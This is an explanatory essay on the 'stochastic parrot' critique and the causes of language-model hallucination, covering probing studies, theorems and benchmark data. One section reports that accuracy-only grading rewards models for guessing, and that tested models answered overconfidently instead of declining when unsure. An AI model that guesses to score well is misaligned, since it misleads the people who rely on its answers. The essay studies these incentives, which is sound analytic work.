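Bender and Koller's argument also covers only systems trained solely to predict strings. They say it does not apply to a system that trains on, for example, reading-comprehension tests. Developers now give every major chatbot further training of other kinds. On these grounds, *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), an article in the magazine *The Argument*, objects that "stochastic parrot" described the raw product of next-token training and that today's models are nothing like it. The objection is right about the argument's scope, but it doesn't establish that the further training supplies meaning.

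Salvaggio (2026) goes through the 2021 passage line by line and is sympathetic to it, but finds some weak spots. Bender and colleagues wrote that the training data never included anyone sharing thoughts with a listener. Salvaggio notes the easy rebuttal that much of the web consists of people doing exactly this, and answers that the data preserves the surface of those exchanges without the intent. He finds it hardest to accept the claim that a language model's output involves no model of the reader, because a whole industry now tunes that output to an imagined reader.

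### Bender's account of the phrase in 2026

In a May 2026 Medium essay, *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, Bender says that "stochastic parrot" is a description, not an argument or a hypothesis. She also says that "stochastic" means remixing rather than copying, and that the phrase was never a claim about "AI".

She had made similar points in Bender and colleagues' 2025 interview. When Costello suggested that a parrot that produces novel text is hardly parroting, she replied that the word "stochastic" accounts for the novelty. She also preferred the verb "to parrot", meaning to repeat without understanding, because real parrots undoubtedly have inner lives.

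Her remark about "AI" reflects a wider argument. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, because people apply it to protein-structure prediction, chess programs, face matching and text generators. On this view, a program's success at predicting protein structures is no evidence for or against a description of language models. In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, Bender and Inie (2026) recommend describing a system by what people build it to do or use it to do.

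Even as a description, the phrase can be tested and found wrong. If a model's output turned out to depend on an internal representation of what the words are about, "without any reference to meaning" would need at least some qualification. The psychologist Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, is fairer to the original than many critics are, and reads the phrase as shorthand for a broad critique of scale, data and synthetic text. In Lin's account, the trouble began when people took one part of that critique and used it as a complete theory of what these systems can do.

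### Four claims that share the label

*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, counts at least seven claims that people make with the phrase. It complains that someone who loses the argument over one of them can move to another without admitting it. Some of the seven, such as the claim that machines lack consciousness, make no prediction about errors. For judging reliability, it is enough to separate four claims:

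- **Models handle form without meaning.** This is the claim in the 2021 passage.
- **Models can only recombine their training data.** An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, brings up the phrase just after doubting that a system that builds text one word at a time will produce new ideas. Li's use of the phrase also belongs here.
- **Models have no grasp of whether a statement is true.** Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, cite the phrase while arguing that models "cannot discern truth or verify explanations".
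- **Nobody answers for the output.** Salvaggio takes a stochastic parrot to be, roughly, a system that produces fluent text with no informed intention and no accountability.

A person can consistently accept any one of these and reject the rest.

### Form without meaning

The best-known experiment on this claim, described in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024), used the board game Othello. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", without the rules or a description of the board. It learned to produce legal moves most of the time, and the game has far too many positions for a model to memorise them all.

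The researchers then looked for a representation of the board inside the model. They trained a probe, a small separate program that predicts from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares is black, white or empty. The probe was wrong on 1.7% of squares, or about one square per board.

This result alone does not prove that the model represents the board. The model's internal activity must contain some record of the moves so far, and a probe that had learned the rules could work out the board from that record. To test whether the model uses such a representation, the researchers altered the internal activity that encoded a square, in effect turning a black disc white, and let the model continue. Its predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board, so the model was using its representation of the board to choose moves.

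This counts against the claim that no model of the world lies behind a language model's output, at least for one small model and one small world. It also undermines the premise that forms alone hold too little information, because the lists of moves held enough to recover the board. Bender and Koller had anticipated an appeal to internal representations, and replied that these capture similarity between words but that nothing connects them to a state of affairs that would make them true or false. That reply works less well here, because the representation of a square is correct or incorrect depending on the disc on it. The result doesn't affect their point about intent, since a list of moves doesn't communicate anything. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly find strong evidence that language models in general represent the world, but leave open whether they have the kind of stable goals that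 beliefs and desires require.

Othello is also an unusually favorable case, because a complete list of moves determines the position of every disc. No amount of text about returns can establish what one shop's policy is today. A model could have an excellent internal representation of how refunds work and still give a customer the wrong return deadline.

Evidence on the other side comes from models' use of shortcuts, patterns in a test that lead to the right answer for the wrong reason. Bender and Koller cite two studies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In the first, by Niven and Kao, BERT did surprisingly well at choosing the assumption that makes an argument work. Its score fell to chance when they added reworded examples in which a negation reversed the right answer, so that telltale words appeared equally often with right and wrong answers. In the second, McCoy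 and colleagues suspected that BERT judged whether one sentence follows from another mainly by how many words they share. BERT scored well below chance on a test where that method gives wrong answers.

Both results are from 2019 and concern a model much weaker than today's. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* argues that such brittleness has been receding as models improve, and cites models' results in research mathematics. But the studies still show how a good test score can mislead. Suppose the shop tests its chatbot on 5,000 old refund claims and finds an error rate of 1%. Nearly all the claims containing "crack" are about broken kettles, and the chatbot has learned to approve claims with "crack" in them. Then the shop starts selling crackle-glaze vases. A customer who dislikes the colour of one mentions the glaze and gets a refund for damage.

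The claim about meaning is useful to an operator because it leads to a testable prediction. If a model relies on shortcuts, an error rate measured on familiar cases will not hold for unfamiliar ones. The shop can test this without settling what meaning is. Lin recommends testing the whole service, with its tools and instructions, and checking whether it performs as well when the input changes slightly.

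### Recombined training data

The crudest form of this claim is that models copy, which they sometimes do. Bender and colleagues warned in 2021 that large models follow their training data closely enough for people to extract specific information from them, including personal details, and cited work in which larger models were more susceptible than smaller ones. They listed this as a separate risk because it doesn't depend on the output seeming coherent. Lin agrees that models reproduce snippets, especially boilerplate and famous passages, but says that most output recombines patterns from many sources. People with access to the training data can check whether a given reply is a copy by comparing the two.

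Copying would make one kind of hallucination rarer. A system that could only repeat complete passages might repeat false or outdated ones, but it could not invent an academic reference. Li's example, a reading list of works that do not exist, requires a system that mixes pieces of real references into new ones. If "parrot" means a copier, then parroting and hallucination are nearly opposite faults, and a writer who uses both terms for the same fault must rely mostly on the word "stochastic" to explain it.

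A stronger version of the claim says that models only chain words together by how often they occurred in sequence. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* calls this the Markovian version and rejects it on the grounds that current models are not Markov chains. That is a little too quick, because any model that reads a limited stretch of text and draws the next token from the resulting probabilities fits the formal definition of a Markov chain with a very long memory. But a current language model cannot be a table of counts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a table covering every possible run of five tokens would need about 3 × 10²³ rows, far more than the available text could fill. The model has to generalise from the text it has seen to text it hasn't, and the word "recombine" leaves open how well it does so.

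Two mathematical results from 2026 show how far this can go. In November a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, came out of work with AI. On 24 November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier reported that month in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The exponent measures how quickly the work grows with the size of the matrices, which are square grids of numbers. With the school method, doubling the grid's side length multiplies the work by 8. With an exponent of 9/4 it multiplies the work by about 4.8, and for very large grids no method can do better. Decades of research had lowered the best known exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the final answer to be 2.

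A system that could only repeat its training text would have repeated that expectation. The proof can still be described as a recombination of known symbols and techniques, but so can every proof by a human mathematician. In that loose sense, the claim is true but implies no limit on what a model can produce.

These results are weaker evidence about reliability because in such work a program can reject many bad attempts before anyone relies on them, whereas a refund chatbot sends its first attempt to the customer. Lin describes earlier systems that pair a language model with a program that scores its proposals. One of them, AlphaEvolve, worked on 67 mathematical problems, matched the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. Lin attributes the novelty to the search and the scoring together, and adds that the method is weaker where people disagree about what counts as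 a good answer. Scoring in mathematics is unusually strict. OpenAI, for example, formalised the exponent in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

### No grasp of truth

Floridi and colleagues base their case on an old distinction in the philosophy of science between forming a hypothesis and testing it. Someone who comes home to a wet lawn may suppose that it rained, and can then check whether the street is wet too. In this account, language models produce explanations that resemble those in their training text but do not test them. Floridi and colleagues remark that a model trained only on astrology would give astrologically plausible answers.

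Bender goes further in the 2025 interview, objecting to the word "hallucination" partly because it suggests a system that is mostly right and occasionally wrong. In her view, a model only predicts a likely next word, and if the result is true, "that's by chance".

"By chance" can mean two things here. If it means that nothing in the process aims at truth, it is a fair description of pretraining, but such a process can still have any level of accuracy. A thermometer, for example, doesn't aim at truth but can be accurate. If "by chance" means that true answers are luck, it is wrong, because training and retrieval both tie the output to the facts, though imperfectly. Suppose the shop's prices are whole pounds from £1 to £500. A guesser would get one price in 500 right, while a chatbot given the price list will get nearly all of them right. Anthropic researchers who traced the inner workings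 of a Claude model also found signs that, before it answers, its internal state reflects how much relevant information it has.

Tools complicate the claim further. Lin cites GeneGPT, which gave a language model access to public genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a test of questions about genes, compared with 0.00 to 0.44 for models without tools. Floridi and colleagues accept that other systems can validate a model's answers, but say this "only proves the point", because the model needed them. Similarly, Salvaggio holds that giving a chatbot a timetable to check whether a train has left makes it more useful but changes little about meaning.

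They may both be right, but a passenger on the platform cares about the useful part. The shop should care about which questions its database covers. When the database covers a question, the answer comes from a record. When it doesn't, the model may produce an equally fluent answer based only on what sounds plausible, and the customer can't tell the difference.

Of the four claims, this one bears most directly on the argument for supervision. If models could not tell their true statements from their false ones, they could not warn anyone about the false ones, and the premise that models do not reliably flag their errors would follow. But the way models produce text doesn't settle whether they can tell the difference, or how well, so that has to be measured.

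### Nobody answerable

Engineering progress cannot refute the claim about accountability. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* makes this point about what it calls the social version of the critique, arguing that a system could reason without fault and still not be the kind of thing that takes responsibility for what it asserts. The post adds that this is a fact about social status and not about ability, which is reasonable because people decide whom they hold responsible.

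They can also hold the operator responsible. The 2021 footnote already allowed for this by mentioning the deploying organisation, and Lin notes that a Canadian tribunal has held an airline liable for what its chatbot told a customer.

A company can make somebody answerable for a chatbot's refunds by having an employee approve each one, or by publicly promising to honour all of the chatbot's statements, which requires no reviewer. So the lack of a responsible speaker is a reason to name a responsible party, but not by itself a reason to have a person read every output.

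Accountability affects whether review is worth paying for, even though it doesn't change a chatbot's accuracy. Suppose a shop's chatbot wrongly refuses a £40 refund and the customer gives up. The customer has lost £40, but the shop has lost nothing it will notice, so it has no financial reason to pay for review, whatever the error rate. If a court or regulator makes the shop repay the £40 with a penalty, the error costs the shop money, and checking may become worthwhile.

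### Understanding and reliability come apart

People who understand refunds still make mistakes with them, and medical trials give better evidence that understanding a task doesn't prevent errors. Lin describes a 2024 randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 2 percentage points higher than those with conventional resources, which was not a significant difference, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group. In a later trial with the same cases, doctors and the model assessed each case separately before the model combined their views. Doctors who worked this way scored 82–85%, compared with 75% for those with conventional resources. Scoring written cases is easier than treating patients. Still, doctors understand chest pain in every sense that Bender and Koller could ask for, yet they fell well short of full marks,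 and in the first trial they scored lower than a model that supposedly lacks such understanding.

A system can also perform well without understanding language. The octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment is adequate at small talk. They also say that if models trained only on separate texts in two languages came to translate as accurately as models trained on matched translations, one possible conclusion would be that accurate translation doesn't require understanding either language. And they grant that memorised responses might earn high scores wherever perfection is not expected.

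Suppose 900 of the shop's 1,000 daily questions are only about how long a customer has to return something, and the chatbot copies the right sentence from the current policy every time. The chatbot is parroting, but it could answer these questions without supervision. The difficulty is the other 100 questions, such as the one about the opened sale item, to which two rules apply. Unless something separates these questions from the 900, the chatbot will answer them by copying a sentence too.

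Before the shop lets the chatbot act alone, it therefore needs to answer narrower questions than whether the chatbot is a stochastic parrot. The most important is whether the chatbot relies on shortcuts, because if it does, its test results will not carry over to the vases. Whether it can recognise a question it will probably get wrong matters nearly as much. The shop will look harder for both faults if it has to pay for them. A lack of original ideas matters least, because the chatbot should give customers the shop's existing returns policy.

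## Why language models produce false statements

Language models rarely misspell a word or name the wrong capital of France, yet they readily invent a stranger's birthday. A common explanation of hallucination, which Li shares, is that it follows from parroting, but this doesn't account for the difference. A shop that wants to know which questions its chatbot will get wrong, and how often, needs a more specific explanation.

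A system that only copied accurate text would not hallucinate. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, define innovation as the probability that a model produces a statement outside its training data. They prove that, in their setting, a model can hallucinate only if it innovates, and that a model that innovates will almost certainly hallucinate. Adding training data does not prevent this as long as the model keeps innovating.

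Their result assumes that all statements missing from the training data are equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for strangers' birthdays, which can't be inferred from the text, but not for arithmetic. A chatbot that has never seen a £73 order with a 10% restocking fee can still work out that the refund is £65.70. Making statements that aren't in the training data is therefore risky mainly where the facts follow no pattern.

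Predicting one word at a time is not the cause either. As *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out, people also speak one word at a time, and any set of probabilities for whole documents can be rewritten as probabilities for the next word. The trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s made different mistakes because they chose each word based only on the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He", such a model uses only "out of" in both cases. It has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", so it gets at least half of the endings wrong. False statements can mislead people only once a model is good enough to make them plausible. Kalai and Vempala (2023) remark in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that hallucination was not a major problem for trigram models because they mostly produced gibberish.

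### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala calculated how often a base model should be expected to hallucinate even if its training text contained no errors. They considered arbitrary facts, which no rule can determine, such as a woman having had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is predicting well, but if a model makes up a complete sentence of this kind about a named person, it will almost always be false. Pretraining rewards good prediction, which doesn't guarantee the true statements a customer wants.

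Suppose a town has 1,000 residents and a training text mentions their birthdays 1,600 times, each time for a resident picked at random. About 200 residents will never be mentioned. A method that goes back to Alan Turing, and that I. J. Good published in 1953, estimates the missing share from the text alone. The estimate is the share of mentions that are about someone who is mentioned only once. Here that is about 320 of the 1,600 mentions, or 20%, which matches the 20% of residents who are missing.

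When a base model completes "Her birthday is" for one of the 200 people whose birthdays are missing from its training data, it has no basis for choosing a date. It gives one anyway because it imitates people who wrote such sentences knowing the date, and it will be right about once in 365 attempts.

Kalai and Vempala prove that, under some assumptions about how the facts are distributed, the following holds for at least 99% of possible training sets:

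$$\text{hallucination rate}\ \ge\ \widehat{MF}-\text{miscalibration}-\frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|}-\frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here *n* is the number of facts in the training text, counting repeats, and $\widehat{MF}$ is the share of them that appear exactly once. A model is calibrated in this sense if the statements it gives a certain probability each make up, on average, that share of real text. The last two terms are small when the training text is large and there are vastly more plausible falsehoods than facts, as with lunches. The bound is useless for birthdays because there are only 364 wrong dates for each right one, which makes one of those terms 300/364, or about 82%.

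The 320 birthdays mentioned only once matter to this result because they indicate how much the text leaves out. A model could memorise all of them, so the result does not imply that models get wrong the facts they have seen once.

### From recognising errors to making them

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* reaches a similar result with a more general argument that also applies to birthdays. A system that generates only valid statements must in effect be able to tell them from invalid ones, so a system that can't do this will generate some invalid statements. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a revised version in *Nature* in April, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

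They set up an imaginary test called "Is-It-Valid". Half of its items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test if one counts it as answering "valid" whenever it gives a statement a probability above a certain threshold. The theorem is

$$\text{err}\ \ge\ 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

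with these symbols:

- err is the probability that the base model generates an error.
- err<sub>iiv</sub> is the share of the Is-It-Valid test that it gets wrong.
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and the threshold is 1/|E|.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training text that does.

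Suppose the model has learned the birthdays of 800 residents but has never seen those of the other 200, and makes statements about all 1,000 equally often. There are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones, so the threshold is 1 in 364,000. For a known resident, the model always gives the right date, so that statement has a probability of 1 in 1,000. For an unknown resident, it spreads the same 1 in 1,000 evenly over 365 dates, so each statement has a probability of 1 in 365,000, just under the threshold. The model therefore labels every statement about the unknown residents an error. This mislabels the 200 true ones, which make up 20% of the valid half of the test, or 10% of the whole.

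This model is perfectly calibrated, because 80% of its output and 80% of the text lie above the threshold. By the theorem, its error rate is at least 2 × 10% − 1/364 − 0, or 19.7%. The actual rate is 19.9% of all its statements, because the model outputs a wrong date for 364/365 of the unknown residents.

Adding many examples of "I don't know" to the training text does not remove the problem, because Kalai and colleagues extend the theorem to questions and to text that contains such replies. Roughly speaking, the model learns how often people decline to give a birthday, but it needs to decline when it has not learned the birthday. If 20% of a billion training examples are facts mentioned only once, their theorem for arbitrary facts implies that a calibrated base model has an error rate of at least 19%. They also describe a calibrated algorithm with an error rate of only about 20%, so the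 bound could not be much higher. With 10,000 examples, however, the allowance for sampling is about 90 percentage points, so the theorem gives no useful bound.

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), by Miranda Muqing Miao and Michael Kearns, tests this relationship experimentally. Kalai and colleagues think it largely supports the theory. Miao and Kearns found that the coefficients varied a lot with the data and with the type and size of model, so they drew only qualitative conclusions. They also note that miscalibration depends on the true distribution of facts, which nobody can usually observe. So although the formula explains where errors come from, a shop can't use it to calculate its chatbot's error rate.

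### Errors that the theorem does not require

Rarity does not explain invented academic references, Li's example. Kalai and Vempala expect a published article to appear many times in training data, on its author's website and in indexes and reference lists, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent one. They suggest limited capacity as a possible cause, since a model must store much besides article titles.

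Guo and Li (2026) develop that idea in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*. They compare a model's memory for facts with a Bloom filter, a compact way of storing a list. If a shop stored its valid voucher codes in one, the filter would never reject a valid code, but it would accept a few invalid ones. Guo and Li prove that when memory is limited, the most efficient strategy is to be highly confident in some falsehoods, even with perfect data and optimal training. Their experiments on synthetic and real data agreed with this result. But the strategy that makes the best use of memory is not necessarily best for users, and facts can be kept in a database instead. Kalai and Vempala also defend looking facts up, even in a database built only from the training text.

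Other errors occur because the model is poorly suited to the task. In 2025, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. Models receive text as tokens, in this case D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning, spelled the word first and counted correctly. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* also attributes errors to falsehoods in the training text, problems too hard for any computer, and unusual questions. For example, a model trained on many copies of the riddle about a pound of feathers and a pound of lead may get a variant wrong.

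Two limits of the theory matter a lot for the refund chatbot. First, Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model should misreport a document it has in front of it, because the document is there to check against. If retrieval supplies the current returns policy, the theorem about rare facts does not imply that the chatbot must get it wrong. Second, the bounds apply only to calibrated models, and the further training that turns a base model into a chatbot can reduce both hallucination and calibration. OpenAI measured this loss of calibration in GPT-4 on a multiple-choice exam. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* accordingly states that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, so the fact that finished chatbots still produce them needs a further explanation.

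### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech blame false statements on the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a score. A model asked for an unfamiliar birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point if it names a date and no chance if it declines to answer. Over thousands of questions, a model that always guesses scores higher than an equally knowledgeable one that says when it doesn't know.

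"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential tests from four leaderboards and found that nine gave no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful but honest reply may get 3 or 4, while a "fair" reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6.

Penalizing wrong answers can greatly change how models rank. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA test, getting 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the questions, got 16.0% right and got 20.8% wrong. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but if each error subtracts a point, it scores −56 per 100 questions, compared with −5 for GPT-5-mini. When the instructions told both models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini declined almost nothing and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%, so its lower accuracy without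 those instructions was not because it knew less.

The proposed remedy is to state a penalty for errors in the question itself. Let *t* be the confidence above which an answer is wanted. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right can expect a score of

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. If *t* is 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, which is a slip.) A guess with 60% confidence then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should decline. At 80% confidence the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, and it should answer.

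A shop can set the confidence threshold *t* from its own costs. If a correct reply about a warranty saves £1 of an employee's time and a wrong one costs £3, the chatbot should answer only when it is more than 75% sure and otherwise pass the question to an employee. If a wrong reply costs £9, the threshold rises to 90%. Both rules assume that the chatbot's confidence matches how often it is right.

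In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They added a safeguard in which each model answered every question twice, and the system gave an answer only if the model judged its two answers consistent. The table shows the average score per question on SimpleQA, first under ordinary scoring and then with a stated penalty of 1 point per error.

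| Model | Accuracy, no safeguard | Accuracy, with safeguard | Stated penalty, no safeguard | Stated penalty, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard reduced errors in every model, but a developer would have adopted it only if the scoring included the penalty, since accuracy alone favored rejecting it every time. The models were also badly overconfident. With stated penalties of 3 or 9 points and no safeguard, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

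This experiment is good evidence that ordinary scoring hides the benefit of caution, but weaker evidence that scoring is the main reason chatbots hallucinate, because it did not involve training any models. Showing that scoring is the main cause would require training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules and comparing their error rates. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state how sure they want a model to be, so a model that behaves well when told the penalty for errors might still guess when a user asks a question without stating one. Search does not remove the incentive to guess, since the model still gains by guessing when the search finds nothing.

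### When a name seems familiar

The third explanation concerns what happens inside a model as it answers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a "replacement model" that approximates the original using 30 million "features", units that often correspond to recognisable concepts, such as Texas or capital cities. They then graphed which features influenced which others as the model produced an answer.

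A graph of this kind is only a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers tested it by intervening in that model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude answered "Austin", and the graph suggested that it had first identified the state as Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, Claude answered "Sacramento".

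Using the same methods, the researchers found a pathway, active by default, that makes the model decline to answer. Features for familiar names switch it off. If a name is unfamiliar, the pathway stays active and the model replies that it doesn't know. The researchers suggest that many hallucinations occur when the pathway is switched off by mistake, for example because a name is familiar even though the model lacks the fact in question.

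This would explain why a chatbot might decline to answer a question about an obscure kettle but invent a warranty for a famous one. Its training data includes hundreds of reviews that name the famous kettle, but few of them mention the warranty. If the explanation is right, a shop should test its chatbot especially on obscure details of well-known products.

Ferrando and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a similar mechanism in Google's small Gemma 2 2B. They identified directions in the model's internal activity that distinguish known from unknown names. By strengthening the "unknown" direction, they could make the model refuse questions about people and things it knew. By strengthening the "known" direction, they could make it invent details about unknown ones when it would otherwise have refused. They found these directions in the base model, but the same directions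 also controlled refusals in the chat version, so chat training seems to have linked an existing signal to refusal.

That finding fits well with the statistical account. A base model may detect that a name is unfamiliar, but pretraining does little to teach it to say so, since the text it imitates usually states the fact. Later training can teach it to decline, but accuracy scores favour models that decline less. The finding also counts against the strongest form of the parrot explanation, which holds that nothing inside a model distinguishes what it has learned from what it is making up.

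The evidence comes from few models, however. Lindsey and colleagues' graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. Even in those examples, they explain only a small fraction of what the model does, and the replacement model they analyze is an imperfect copy of the original. They describe their cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist, but do not guarantee that the same mechanisms operate elsewhere. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that Ferrando and colleagues ran their tests only in English. These studies do not establish what share of a current chatbot's errors comes from misplaced familiarity.

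### The proof that hallucination is inevitable

Developers can do something about the three causes described so far, but Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue that no improvement can eliminate hallucination. They define a "formal world" by a function *f* that assigns exactly one correct answer to every question. A model hallucinates if, however much training it has had, its answer to some question differs from *f*'s.

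Their proof uses diagonalization, a method that Georg Cantor invented in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. List all the models in a row-by-row table, with each stage of a model's training as a separate row, and list all possible questions across the top. Fill in every answer. The corner of such a table might look like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
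|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model B | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model C | no | yes | **no** |
| Correct answer | no | no | yes |

Reversing each answer on the diagonal gives the last row, so model A is wrong on question 1, model B on question 2 and model C on question 3. The full table is infinite, but the same rule makes every model in it wrong on at least one question. If the correct answer to question n instead differs from the answers of all the first n models, every model is wrong infinitely often. Xu and colleagues apply this to any single model that a computer could run. They infer that a model cannot eliminate its hallucinations by checking its own work, and that hallucination is inevitable in the real world because the formal world is part of it.

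They conclude that language models cannot be used automatically in any safety-critical decision without external aids such as "guardrails, fences, knowledge base, and human control". By "fences" they mean a list of critical tasks that nobody should fully automate. They call this conclusion a direct corollary of the proof.

The proof constructs the correct answers to contradict the models, so it shows that for every model there is some possible world in which it errs. It does not show that every model errs in the actual world, let alone on the questions that a particular service receives. A shop's chatbot, for example, only needs to be right about the shop's actual returns policy, not every conceivable one.

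The proof also doesn't rely on anything specific to language models. It applies to any program that answers every question, including conventional software that already makes safety-critical decisions, so if it ruled out language models, it would rule out that software too. It also gives no reason to prefer a human reviewer, who wouldn't be right in every possible world either. Xu and colleagues separately argue that humans should control such decisions because they call for empathy and ethical judgement, which may be a good reason but doesn't depend on the theorem.

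Even if accepted as stated, their conclusion does not require a person, because their list of aids includes a knowledge base as well as human control. They accept that the theorem no longer applies once a model gets information about the right answers from outside its training examples, such as from a database or a calculator, though they consider it an open question how well such aids work at scale. A refund chatbot that retrieves the policy and looks up the order already has aids of this kind.

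### Infinitely many errors, and very few

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept and strengthen the diagonal proof but deny that it explains any practical problem. The number of questions a model would get wrong can be infinite while the probability of being asked one is tiny. For example, if a machine picks the number 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on, it will pick a number above 20 less than once in a million tries on average, even though there are infinitely many such numbers.

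With enough correct training examples, the probability of hallucination can provably be made as close to zero as anyone likes. The algorithm in the proof, called Rote Memorizer, achieves this by parroting in the strictest sense. It stores the questions and answers it has seen, repeats the stored answer when a question recurs, and otherwise returns an empty reply.

Nobody could build a useful service with this algorithm. An alphabet of 27 characters allows more than 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters, and the training data may need to include nearly all of the ones that customers might type. Suzuki and colleagues say that the algorithm can require a huge amount of data and that they do not recommend it. They argue that if a chatbot hallucinates too often, the cause is its data or its algorithm, and that the diagonal proof does not excuse the failure.

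*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi and Wei, 2026) studies how often errors occur when an algorithm sees examples from an unknown language and must keep producing valid strings. Such an algorithm may make mistakes forever while the share of its outputs that are wrong shrinks to zero, as it would if only the 10th, 100th, 1,000th and so on were wrong. The paper proves that, for some collections of languages, an algorithm can stay within one error rate but not a lower one. This work is abstract and far removed from chatbots, but it addresses how often errors occur, which is more useful to know than whether they ever stop.

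The other reply to the proof is that a model can abstain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes a system that never hallucinates because it answers only with a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. Xu and colleagues also grant that a model that never answers never hallucinates. OpenAI's summary of the research, which has the same title, adds that it can be easier for a model to recognize its limits than to answer correctly. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one with some knowledge has to estimate its confidence in its answer.

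Abstention still leaves work for people. If the chatbot declines 100 of 1,000 questions a day, an employee has to answer those 100 or the customers go without. Abstention can limit human work to the questions the chatbot declines, but only if it declines the right ones.

For a real service, "inevitable" means that no one can guarantee a correct answer to every possible question, so the shop should have a way to correct mistakes, as it would with human staff. The word doesn't indicate how common mistakes will be. Suppose two shops each pay 1,000 refunds a day. One shop's chatbot gets 2% of them wrong, or 20 a day, and the other's gets one in a million wrong, or about one every three years. Errors are inevitable at both shops, but review that saves the first 56p per refund, as in the earlier £40 example, would save the second about three thousandths of a penny.

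## How often current models are wrong, and what the measurements show

In autumn 2026, leading language models answered 2% to 20% of the questions in one hard factual test incorrectly. On questions that people find easy, the best models were wrong 2% to 4% of the time. A refund chatbot's error rate could fall outside both ranges, because its customers ask different questions and it is given the shop's documents. These figures support the first premise of the argument for supervision only to the extent that the tests resemble the work the model will do.

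### How a hallucination test works

The hard test is AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently of their developers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place.

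The agent also rewrote or dropped questions that were ambiguous or depended too much on one source. "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It dropped a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last changed. The designers then tried the questions on models from many laboratories to make sure the final set was hard enough. Only an expert in the field is supposed to know the answers.

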